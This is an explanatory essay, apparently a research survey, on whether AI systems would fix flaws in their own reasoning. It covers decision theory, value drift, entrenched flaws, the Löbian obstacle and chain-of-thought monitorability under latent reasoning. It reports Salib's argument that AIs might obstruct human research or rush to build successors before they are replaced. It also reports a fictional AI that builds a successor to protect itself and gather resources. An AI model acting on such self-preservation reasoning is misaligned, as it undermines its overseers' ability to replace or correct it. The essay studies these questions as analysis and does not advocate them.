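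- Before the copying, a change would cause both versions to cooperate. The agent would get 2 instead of 1, so it modifies itself.
- After the copying, a change would affect only one of them. If the agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from betraying. It leaves itself alone, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

The agent has the same goals both times. It refuses the second change because it treats its copy's decision as independent of its own, although two identical programs in identical situations must make the same decision.

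Decision theorists call the agent that CDT would build "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, its behaviour in Newcomb's problem depends on whom Omega examined. Suppose the CDT agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. If Omega examines the new agent at 8, the new agent takes one box. If Omega examined the original at 6 and predicted what its successor would do, the new agent takes both. Any further agents it builds will keep the same 7 a.m. cutoff. Yudkowsky thinks that Son of CDT and agents using a version of logical decision theory are both reflectively consistent, so neither would rewrite itself into the other.

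This difference could be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has an AI's original source code and has written a computer virus. If released, the virus would cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each, unless the AI paid the researcher $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can make itself incapable of paying before the researcher decides.

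A causal decision theory (CDT) agent reasons that the researcher will predict its behaviour from its old code, which it can no longer alter. If the researcher predicts that it will pay, the virus will be released anyway, and the agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If the researcher predicts that it won't pay, there will be no virus, and making itself unable to pay is pointless. It therefore leaves itself able to pay, and the researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. The agent might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it. An agent using logical decision theory would make the change, and the researcher would foresee this and not release the virus, so the agent would lose nothing.

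A CDT agent might escape some of these losses without adopting another theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses the suggestion that an agent facing Omega should be unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. Suppose the agent thinks the two equally likely and cares about the real agent's money in either case. Taking only box B then has a 50 per cent chance of causing the real box B to contain $1,000,000, and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000, so a CDT agent would take only box B. Similar doubts might persuade it to protect itself from the blackmailer. This solution depends on the agent's beliefs about how others predict it, so the problem could return if those beliefs changed.

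### Flaws, or only differences?

The objection that these systems are merely different from us, with no flaws to correct, is correct for goals, because the paperclip maker does very well by its own. Yudkowsky similarly describes such "bugs" as bugs from a human standpoint.

The robot with the two levers wants reward, but it loses two-thirds of what it could have had because it believes something false about the right lever. An engineer who knew the facts could show the robot that this is a mistake judged by its own goal, not just a difference, if the robot were willing to watch someone else pull the lever.

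Decision theory is harder to classify. Both sides agree that the CDT agent ends up poorer than its rival after meeting the blackmailer. CDT's defenders answer that it made the best of a bad situation, and that Omega and the blackmailer reward people for being irrational. Wanting to change in order to collect a reward doesn't show that the change would improve one's reasoning. If a billionaire paid $1 million to anyone who sincerely believed that whales were fish, many people would want the belief, but it would still be false. *Functional Decision Theory* argues in reply that a theory which advises people to stop using it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct one.

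A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute. Two systems with the same goals and the same knowledge of physics could examine themselves indefinitely, and one would still end up paying blackmailers while the other refused. So developers who want a particular result can't count on the system to reach it later.

### Could the system defer to people?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that these settings won't correct themselves, but suggested that developers could address the problem in two ways. They could try to find the right prior and decision theory and build them in, or they could build a system that wants to follow human judgement, including the judgements people would make if they thought harder. Such a system would treat its prior and decision theory as temporary and replace them with whatever people would endorse. Christiano considered the second approach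 much more promising because developers need techniques for deferring to people about values anyway, and the same techniques should work for priors and decision theories.

Yudkowsky worried that this moves the problem into the system's model of human judgement. He gave the example of a developer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small sum, say $10, and promises an enormous benefit, say saving 10^30 lives. If an AI gives the promise a probability of 10^-20, the expected benefit is 10 billion lives, so the AI pays, and it would pay the next stranger too. An AI trained to predict which actions people approve of might learn a rule that fits all its training examples but fails in such an extreme case. Christiano doubted that cases like Pascal's mugging or blackmail would arise for the kind of systems he had in mind. He thought his approach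 was just as promising for existing machine-learning systems as for more powerful ones.

If an AI defers to people, its developers have fewer things to get right at the start, but they still have some. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that a realistic agent will let people revise its settings only if its current goal already favours that. The agent also needs a prior that lets it learn what people think. For example, a robot convinced that asking a question would lead to ruin would never ask. People also don't agree on the answer to Newcomb's problem, so the system would have to work out what they would conclude after more reflection.

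### Settling too early

Long reflection can go wrong for both people and machines. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Stuart Armstrong considers someone who revises their general moral principles and particular judgements to make them consistent, and stops when they no longer want to change anything. By then they endorse their own views, but the stopping rule doesn't require them to compare those views with the values they started from.

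Armstrong argues that errors along the way will tend to make such a process stop too soon. Suppose someone values both individual freedom and the preservation of traditional cultures. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping one makes their remaining views easier to reconcile. Those remaining views are then unlikely to lead them back to the value they dropped. If each round of revision carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a value for good, the chance of having lost it is 63 per cent after 100 rounds and 95 per cent after 300. More computing power could make errors rarer in each round, but it would also let a system go through many more rounds.

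He lists four kinds of remedy: making fewer errors, specifying most of the answer in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise and avoid bad stopping points. One commenter on the post argued that dropping a value doesn't make a person consistent with their original morality, so someone who kept comparing their new views with their old ones could notice the loss and repair it. This seems sound, but the person must still care what their old views were. Another commenter doubted that any set of values could be both stable and good, and suggested learning to live with some inconsistency.

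A third commenter proposed a rule that resolving an inconsistency must never make a morality simpler. Armstrong had similarly suggested that an AI's values should stay about as complex as human ones. The rule would protect the person who was about to give up on traditional cultures. But another commenter pointed out that someone who has one moral code for their own race and another for everyone else could become more consistent by adopting a single code for all. The rule would block that change too, because it would make their morality simpler.

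## What could stop a system from replacing reasoning it knows to be flawed?

A system can leave a flaw in its reasoning even when it knows about the flaw and has a better method. Other parts of the system may depend on the flawed part and break if it changes. The system may value the flawed habit for its own sake, or keep it because other agents treat the system better as a result. It may also doubt that it would still pursue the same goals without the flaw.

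### When other parts depend on the flaw

Suppose a flaw costs a system 1 unit a day, and the system expects to run for another 1,000 days. Repairing the flaw costs 200 units, and a repair that goes wrong does 50,000 units of damage. If the chance of that is p, the repair is worth

1,000 − 200 − 50,000p

At a 1 per cent risk, the system gains 300 units by making the repair. At 2 per cent it loses 200, so it should leave the flaw alone. The break-even point is 1.6 per cent.

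The risk of replacing a flawed part depends partly on how many other parts rely on it. Suppose each of those parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing after the change, and a single failure would cause the damage. The repair is then worthwhile with 16 dependent parts but not with 17. At 17, the flawed part is entrenched, which means the expected harm from changing it outweighs the benefit, even though the flaw is as harmful as it was with 16.

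Careful testing can make the repair worthwhile again. If the system spends 300 units on tests that cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it gains 250 units overall. The original repair can also be worthwhile if the system has longer left to run. With 10,000 days left, it produces a net gain at any risk below 19.6 per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks entrenchment is very common. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he argues that systems which adapt to one context, including brains, software, product designs, species and single cells, tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He explains this by distinguishing content, which people can change without changing the rest of a system, from architecture, which they can't. In a library, a new book is content and the shelving scheme is architecture. A library with ten million books may keep a bad scheme forever, while one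 with a hundred can switch to a better scheme in an afternoon.

Hanson was replying to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who had given examples in 2015 of software that became more flexible with age. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux to run Unix on one type of PC, and it now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android. The Apache web server's name is a pun on how heavily programmers have patched it. Lemire also argued that if old software grew inflexible, every start-up would have to write its own database and web server, which would cost millions. In his view, programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it.

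Hanson answers that Linux and Apache could grow so large because they never had to change their core architecture. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again, and he thinks this happens far too often for youthful arrogance to explain it. His answer is plausible, but it makes his thesis hard to test, because whenever a large system survives a big change, he can say that the change didn't affect its architecture.

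It is also unclear how far the thesis applies to neural networks. One of Hanson's readers argued that software rots because most half-finished changes to a program stop it working, whereas training alters a network in small steps and each version still runs. Hanson doubted that networks would avoid rot once they had to deal with equally complex systems. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues tracked through most of Pythia's training would fit his view, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the heuristics worked well enough for training to put little pressure on the model to replace them.

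### Rebuilding from scratch

A system may be able to build a complete replacement alongside an entrenched part instead of repairing the part in place. The old version keeps running in the meantime and can take over again if the replacement fails. Suppose rebuilding takes 400 units instead of 200, but the fallback limits the damage from a failure to 5,000. At a 2 per cent risk of failure, the system now gains 500 units, and at 10 per cent it still gains 100.

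AI has already made it much cheaper to rebuild some software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, his widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He estimated that a small team would need a year to do this by hand, with no time for bug fixes or new features. With AI agents, the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

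The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how parallel agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days, with two hostile reviews of each set of changes. At first none of the new code would compile into a program that a computer could run. The agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

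Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the figures come from an interested party. But the new version of Bun does work. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices. AI agents had therefore rebuilt part of the software that people use to run AI agents, though not the model that does the reasoning.

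This is good evidence that ordinary code doesn't have to stay entrenched, because it greatly reduces the work of starting again. It is weaker evidence about replacing a way of reasoning. The agents were translating a program that already worked, so they could compare the new version with the old one and use a compiler to find many of the mistakes. A system trying to remove a flaw from its reasoning needs the new version to behave differently in some cases, and it has to know which differences are improvements, which a compiler can't determine. If the reasoning is in a network's weights, the system also lacks the half a million lines of readable code that the agents started from.

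### Shortcuts that have become values

Even if caring about friends began as an easier substitute for calculating personal advantage, most people would refuse to replace their affection with a perfect calculation, because they now value their friends for their own sake. Affection may be an inefficient way to get ahead, but it is also one of the reasons they want to get ahead.

Evolution produced many values like this. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, and people ended up wanting food, sex and company. Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that learning about natural selection hasn't changed these priorities. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20 per cent more fertile.

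On one view, all the values of intelligent systems depend on context. Someone might be generous with friends and bargain hard at work, without a single goal behind both. According to shard theory, a proposal by the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, such values come from the rewards an agent received in the past. The essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* builds on shard theory to argue that agents with these values would not turn themselves into maximisers of a fixed utility function, because doing so would conflict with their existing values. Its author would refuse a pill that caused this change.

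The opposite view is that a capable system would reflect on this collection of values and tidy it up. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the example of an AI that replaces its curiosity with a calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that such reflection could undo in an afternoon any progress developers had made towards humane goals.

A system may replace or keep reasoning it knows to be flawed, depending on what it counts as a benefit. Suppose a robot spends 10 hours a week exploring out of curiosity, and what it learns saves it 6 hours of work. A careful calculation would pick out only the most promising places, which would take 2 hours to explore and save 5. If the robot wants information only because it saves work, it loses 4 hours a week by following curiosity and would gain 3 by following the calculation, so it should replace curiosity. If it also values each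 hour of exploring as much as an hour saved, curiosity is worth 6 hours a week (10 + 6 − 10) and the calculation 5 (2 + 5 − 2), so it should stay curious.

A reader of *Contra "Strong Coherence"* made a different objection, that an agent could keep its own values and build a maximiser as a separate system. People are in this position now, building AI systems with designs quite unlike their own minds. The essay's author replied that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly, and that people can only search for one through processes such as training, which don't produce maximisers. The reader thought that a capable system could learn to design one directly within a few years, for instance by adding a loop to an existing mind that scores every plan against a fixed goal.

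The fictional scenario *AI 2027* describes a system that leaves its many conflicting heuristics in place for now because it can't tell which of them are its real goals. It puts off the difficult questions about its values and builds a successor with one goal, which is to keep the original system safe and gather resources for it.

A system might also keep a value and drop some of the habits that came with it. For example, someone who cares about their friends may notice that they mostly help whichever friend wrote last, and start keeping a list. They are using the value to correct a shortcut that serves it. Reflection seems more likely to lead to this than to keeping every habit or replacing them all, at least for a system that endorses some values more firmly than others.

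### Dispositions that deter others

Some habits look irrational when an agent acts on them but are useful because others expect them. Suppose a supplier can gain 10 by cheating a company, which would lose 10. Suing afterwards would cost the company another 15, recover nothing and cost the supplier 30. A company that calculates afresh after each event won't sue, because it would lose 25 in total instead of 10. The supplier can predict this, so it cheats.

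A company that wants revenge would sue anyway. If the supplier knows this, it expects to lose 20 overall by cheating, so it deals honestly and the company loses nothing. Without the wish for revenge, the company would lose 10 every time it met a supplier like this one. An auditor who looked only at the lawsuit would still call that wish a flaw that cost 15.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, describe one way that training could produce vengeful AI systems. They define a vengeful agent as one that values harming those who have wronged it for its own sake, rather than for a practical purpose. When several agents interact in training, a vengeful agent could do well because others expect it to accept large losses in a conflict, so they give way.

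The advantage depends on others recognising the disposition. In the example, a supplier that puts the chance of revenge below one in three will still cheat, and the vengeful company then loses 25. Macé and colleagues expect that other agents will often respond little to changes in how spiteful an AI is, because they either can't see what determines its preferences or have already committed to a course of action. A hidden wish for revenge only harms the system that has it, so the system would have good reason to remove it.

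A system may also be able to deter others without any taste for revenge. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, discuss updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes whichever action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Their main example again involves Omega, the predictor from Newcomb's problem. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

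0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

An updateless agent therefore pays when the coin lands heads, even though it will get nothing in return. Likewise, it would sue the supplier because it would have wanted to commit to suing. It could also choose a cheaper punishment. If a formal complaint cost the company 2 and the supplier 12, the complaint would be enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a company bent on revenge might still insist on the lawsuit. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on human revenge, which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

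The updateless agent still has to convince the supplier. Most people can recognise a grudge, but few could check that an opponent follows an unusual decision theory. Salib suggests that AI systems might show each other their code, but this would work only if they could understand the relevant parts. Until they can, a simple, well-known disposition may be more useful than a subtler policy that nobody believes the agent will follow.

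Training might not remove an excessive disposition either. Macé and colleagues describe agents that learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal for ever. No agent betrays another during training, so none carries out the punishment, and training never penalises them for being too harsh. The system would discover how harmful its disposition is only when another agent betrayed it by mistake.

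### A small risk, repeated many times

A system that redesigns itself thoroughly might make a very large number of changes. If it makes a billion, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 10^-9)^(10^9) ≈ 63 per cent

To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the system would have to limit the risk of each change to about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing can't establish a risk that low. Even to be 95 per cent confident that a change fails less than once in a billion uses, the system would need about three billion trials without a failure.

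One researcher used this problem to argue for formal proof. He imagined a copy of a human mind running on a computer that tried to make itself superintelligent while keeping its values. If it relied on careful but imperfect judgement, he expected it either to end up with very different values or to stop long before the billionth change because it wasn't confident enough to continue. A proof avoids the risk of error at each step if its axioms are true and the program runs as written.

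Some disasters would also be hard for a system to notice from the inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare drug addiction to a spiral of self-modification, in which one step makes the next more attractive and some people are never willing or able to turn back. Salib similarly argues that an AI successor whose values had drifted would want to preserve its new values, not return to the old ones. The original system would therefore have to foresee the drift.

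The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the risks are independent and the same for every change. A system could instead accept less risk with each change. If it accepts a 1 per cent risk for the first change, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third, and so on, the total risk never exceeds about 1.65 per cent, however many changes it makes. But the thousandth change must have a risk of no more than one in a hundred million, and most useful changes may be riskier than that.

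*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies this trade-off for a safety gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes. It proves that when the permitted risk falls quickly enough, as it does in this schedule, a gate that only classifies changes as safe or dangerous cannot both keep the total risk bounded and continue to accept enough useful changes. A gate that verifies each change can do both, and its benefits grow in proportion to the number of changes.

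*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying agent can keep a guarantee that what it learns from enough examples will hold for new ones, whatever the source of its data, only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could turn itself into. Capacity here means the ability to fit arbitrary patterns. The paper proposes accepting a change only if the new version does better by a clear margin on examples set aside for testing and stays within the capacity limit. A system that kept expanding its capacity would lose the guarantee, though it might still learn well in practice.

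### Why can't a system prove that its successor is sound?

Proof seems to offer a way round these risks, but it runs into a problem when the successor is as strong a reasoner as the original. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove, using a set of axioms and rules T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T:

1. The successor will do only what T proves to be safe.
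2. The original can't work out each of these actions in advance, so it needs a general reason to think they will be safe.
3. The obvious reason is that whatever T proves is true.
4. To use that reason, the original has to prove it within T.

Löb's theorem blocks the last step. The theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives in one line, applies to any system of logic at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic:

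if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X

If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1. So if T is free of contradictions, it can't prove that everything it proves is true. *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting lack of trust the Löbian obstacle.

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine considering a change to its own code can't affirm the soundness of its current reasoning. If it has to prove that the changed version would be reliable, even a trivial change could fail. The machine could prove that a successor with weaker axioms was reliable, but that successor would have to build a still weaker one, and so on. The paper mentions restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, which would protect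 the machine's reasoning but also any flaws in it.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. This limit is separate from the Löbian obstacle, and a system can avoid much of it by choosing changes that are easy to check. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for all of them. One critic of research on the Löbian obstacle made this point and suggested that a self-improving AI could do the same. The reply was that checking a program line by line does not help with a distant successor whose design nobody has thought of yet. To trust that successor, the system needs a general reason to believe that sound reasoners build sound reasoners, and Löb's theorem makes such a reason hard to establish.

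One way to avoid this problem is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and it proposes two that don't. Another way is for the system to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues cite an observation by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. People trust a good doctor without proving that all her judgements will be right, and an AI could trust its successor in a similar way.

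Demski and colleagues try to turn this into theorems. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They prove that an updateless agent trusts its later self in this sense under certain assumptions. One is that agents' rewards depend only on what they do, not on how they reach their decisions. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its later self's best action without knowing what that action will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it.

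The theorem also requires the assumption that the agent coordinates well with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way both times, it gets $5 when it could have had $10. Such an agent would have reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude cases like this.

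The authors call their results mathematical sketches and expect even improved versions to remain "woefully unrealistic". The theorems weaken the claim that no capable agent could ever trust an equally capable successor, but they don't give a real system a way to check whether its successor deserves that trust. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that trust may have to be established again whenever a system changes how it improves itself, because guarantees about the old procedure may not cover the new one.

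### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Salib argues that a capable AI might decide not to improve itself, for the same reasons that some people fear AI. A more capable system with different goals threatens whoever builds it, and an AI has no reliable way to make its successor share its goals. This adds a practical problem to Everitt and colleagues' goal-preservation theorem, since an agent can want to keep its goals without knowing how.

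Salib gives two reasons why an AI may not be able to preserve its goals by training its successor with the scoring rule that trained it, an option people don't have. First, if the rule rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor becomes a competitor for metal. Second, training often gives a system goals that differ from its scoring rule. Suppose the original learned to bend metal into paperclips and now values the bending. Training with the same rule might produce a successor that values casting paperclips in moulds. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would consider the metal wasted. The original can't easily copy its real goal either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it may be unable to read.

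Whether an AI holds back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning its successor (making the successor share its goals). Salib considers the six orders in which these could appear and expects the easiest to come first. Recognising the danger seems to require only part of the understanding needed for self-improvement. Alignment should be hardest, because few of the ways to build a capable successor would produce an aligned one. On this reasoning, an AI would recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and would then wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability for a time, at least if the decision were up to the AI systems.

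However, recognising a danger doesn't always make it sensible to wait. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of its goal as it is, 100 by building a successor that shares the goal, and none by building one that doesn't. If a successor built now has a 30 per cent chance of sharing the goal, the AI expects 30 units from building it. If waiting would raise that chance to 90 per cent and reduce the 100 units only to 95, it expects about 86 from waiting. But if its owners will replace it next year with a model of their own, it may achieve nothing by waiting. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once better ones exist. He treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for them to build a successor before they are replaced, even if it might not share their goals.

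Salib accepts that people may push AI past human level, as they already continue to develop it despite the risks. He thinks AI systems could coordinate better than people, because there might be only a few of them, and some might be exact copies that can predict each other. But the more systems people built, the harder it would be for those systems to keep an agreement. So far there is little sign that AI systems are reluctant to train more capable ones. The agents that Chen and colleagues asked to do this did so, though they were carrying out an assigned task and may have had no lasting goals to protect.

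Salib's argument applies much more to some changes than to others. An AI that fears for its goals has good reason to avoid retraining all its weights, since that could change what it values, but little reason to avoid using a calculator for arithmetic. He regards faster hardware as relatively safe too, though he thinks running at a very different speed could eventually change a system's priorities. So a cautious AI might correct many small mistakes by adding tools and checks around its existing reasoning, without changing the reasoning itself.

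## Would opaque reasoning give way to reasoning that can be read?

A system has to find an error in its reasoning before it can correct it. Whether opacity makes this harder depends on who can't read the reasoning. Suppose one bookkeeper keeps her accounts in a code she invented, while another adds everything up in his head and writes down only the total. An auditor can't follow either of them. But if the total doesn't match the bank's, the first bookkeeper can check her entries, while the second has to start again.

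Opacity plainly hinders self-correction only when the AI itself can't follow the reasoning. An AI might therefore have good reason to give up reasoning that it can't retrace, but no reason of its own to give up a code that it can read, even if people can't.

In present language models, neither people nor the model can read the internal numbers behind the chain of thought. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that researchers should still look for a model's reasoning in those numbers by default, rather than in the text. The text matters too, because a transformer can't do much sequential reasoning without it.

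### Why hard problems need written steps

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers from bottom to top. The largest models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. The top layer's output determines the next token, which then enters at the bottom. The model can also reuse its internal results from earlier tokens, but only in layers above the one that produced them, so a result from layer 60 can reach layer 10 only through a written token. If a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the last, and each step takes one layer, a 100-layer model has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times.

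Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. People can understand it by default because the models learned to use words by predicting human text. The transformer's design guarantees that some information passes through the text, but not that the words keep their ordinary meanings or that all the relevant reasoning appears.

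A model's opaque serial depth is the length of its longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) recommends AI systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth. Such a system could reason for a long time, but it would have to write something down frequently.

### How much fits in a word?

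Each of those written tokens discards most of what the model has calculated. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. An internal vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens. *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists some of what is lost when the model chooses a token, including the alternatives and their probabilities. A model that gives "left" a probability of 51 per cent and "right" 49 per cent may write "left", and a reader can't tell from the text that the two were almost equally likely.

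But 65,536 bits is how much the vector can store, and the usable information may be far less. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a set of vectors as

capacity in bits = m × d × log₂B

where m is the number of vectors, d is the number of coordinates in each that can vary independently, and B is the number of values that a reader can tell apart in each coordinate. Suppose only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates vary independently, and the next layer can reliably distinguish four values in each. The vector then conveys 200 bits, about as much as 12 tokens. Even this much is useful only if the network has learned to put relevant information into the vector and to get it out again.

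The vector also can't contain more information about a problem than the model has received. If the model computes it from a 100-token prompt, there can't be more possible vectors than possible prompts, so the vector can hold at most about 1,700 bits.

Text also carries less information than it could. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) points out that once a model has begun a stock phrase such as "Let me reconsider", the remaining tokens carry almost no information. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the minimum memory for its test tasks, 110 to 281 bits, would fit into 7 to 17 tokens, but a layout with one line per item took about 20 tokens per line. Because a reader needs much more text than the bit count implies, the advantage of vectors over text has to be measured in experiments.

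### Reasoning without words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built an early latent-reasoning system called Coconut. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the question and calculates a vector at its top layer.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds the vector back into the bottom layer as its next input, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
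3. It switches back to text and writes the answer.

Nobody has examples of good latent thoughts for a model to copy, so the researchers started Coconut's training with written solutions. They replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on, and scored the model only on the remaining text. The vectors didn't have to encode the missing words, as long as they helped the model predict that text. Without this gradual schedule, Coconut got 14.4 per cent of school maths problems right, slightly less than the 16.5 per cent for a model that did no intermediate reasoning.

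With the schedule, Coconut scored 34.1 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for written reasoning, but it used about a third as many steps. On puzzles that required finding a route through a web of made-up categories, it scored 97.0 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' ability to keep several routes open. In one puzzle, Coconut slightly favoured one branch at first, then switched to another, whereas a model reasoning in text tended to commit to the first branch it named.

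This explanation may be right, but it accounts for little of the gap. A model trained on the same schedule without latent thoughts scored 95.5 per cent on the puzzles, so most of the advantage came from the training. The latent thoughts made a real difference in maths, where the model without them scored only 21.6 per cent.

Latent reasoning then fell further behind text as researchers tried it on models with more than a billion weights. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report the first method to close the gap in a model with 3 billion weights. The method also finished the thinking phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. They trained each latent position to predict a token from a written solution, and could recover the correct steps from the vectors. Latent reasoning can therefore be both fast and partly readable, at least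 when people train it to match text.

Other systems combine vectors with text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the written token but fed the top-layer vector back in alongside it, which added less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token. Their billion-weight models matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter chains of thought.

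This design affects the two kinds of opacity differently. The model's lower layers can use results they couldn't reach before, but people reading the text may see less of the reasoning. Even so, a system that can use its internal numbers can't necessarily explain them or find a mistake in them.

### How far has opaque reasoning spread?

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The reported technique is looping, in which data passes through some layers several times before the model writes a token. In Astral Codex Ten's example, data goes through the middle two layers of a four-layer model three times, so each token gets eight layers of processing.

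Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reports that Astra made limited use of the technique and that its chain of thought was expected to stay readable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the depth of computation in the company's present models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would raise the same concern. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies might copy the technique and take it much further.

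Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why companies don't already loop their models without limit. Models learned to reason from human text, and developers can't yet train them to think indefinitely without text. Looping also uses computing power that could produce more text. A model with enough power for 1.2 million layer calculations can write 10,000 tokens if it uses 120 layers per token, but only 5,000 if it uses 240.

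Feeding vectors back at every token loosens the limit on opaque depth far more than a few loops do. If a 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens this way, one chain of unwritten reasoning could run through a million layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, mostly in line with the number of layers. They expect slow growth to continue if companies only enlarge standard transformers, but not if companies adopt latent feedback.

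A model's opaque depth depends on which intermediate output counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, which revises a whole block of text over several rounds, has 28.6 times the opaque depth of a similar standard model if its intermediate drafts count as unreadable and 1.1 times if they count as readable, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). Sheffield and colleagues propose counting intermediate text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people understand and developers haven't turned it into a code for something else. A company can use this rule to calculate opaque depth before training a model, but the rule also counts a chain of thought as readable when later training has made it gibberish.

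### Written reasoning that people can't follow

Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning harder to read because it usually rewards only the final answer, so the model gets no reward for keeping its wording close to ordinary language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. Its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, which made the text more readable but reduced performance.

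*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports a finding by Jose (2025) that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that performance fell considerably when these passages were removed. This suggests the passages helped and weren't merely left over from training. But they didn't necessarily help by carrying a private meaning. A passage also gives the model more computation before it answers, and deleting it leaves an unfamiliar gap that could itself cause mistakes. Replacing each passage with a plain translation would better test whether the model needed the strange wording or only what it expressed.

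Sullivan and Koller looked for the conditions that produce this drift. They trained three small models on school maths, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of written solutions. Other models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed what answer the model that wrote it would give. Reinforcement learning made the Llama and Gemma models' text harder to follow than imitation did, but made almost no difference to Qwen's. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, whereas the other two had to learn new ways of reasoning. Sullivan and Koller think unusual language is a side effect of that learning.

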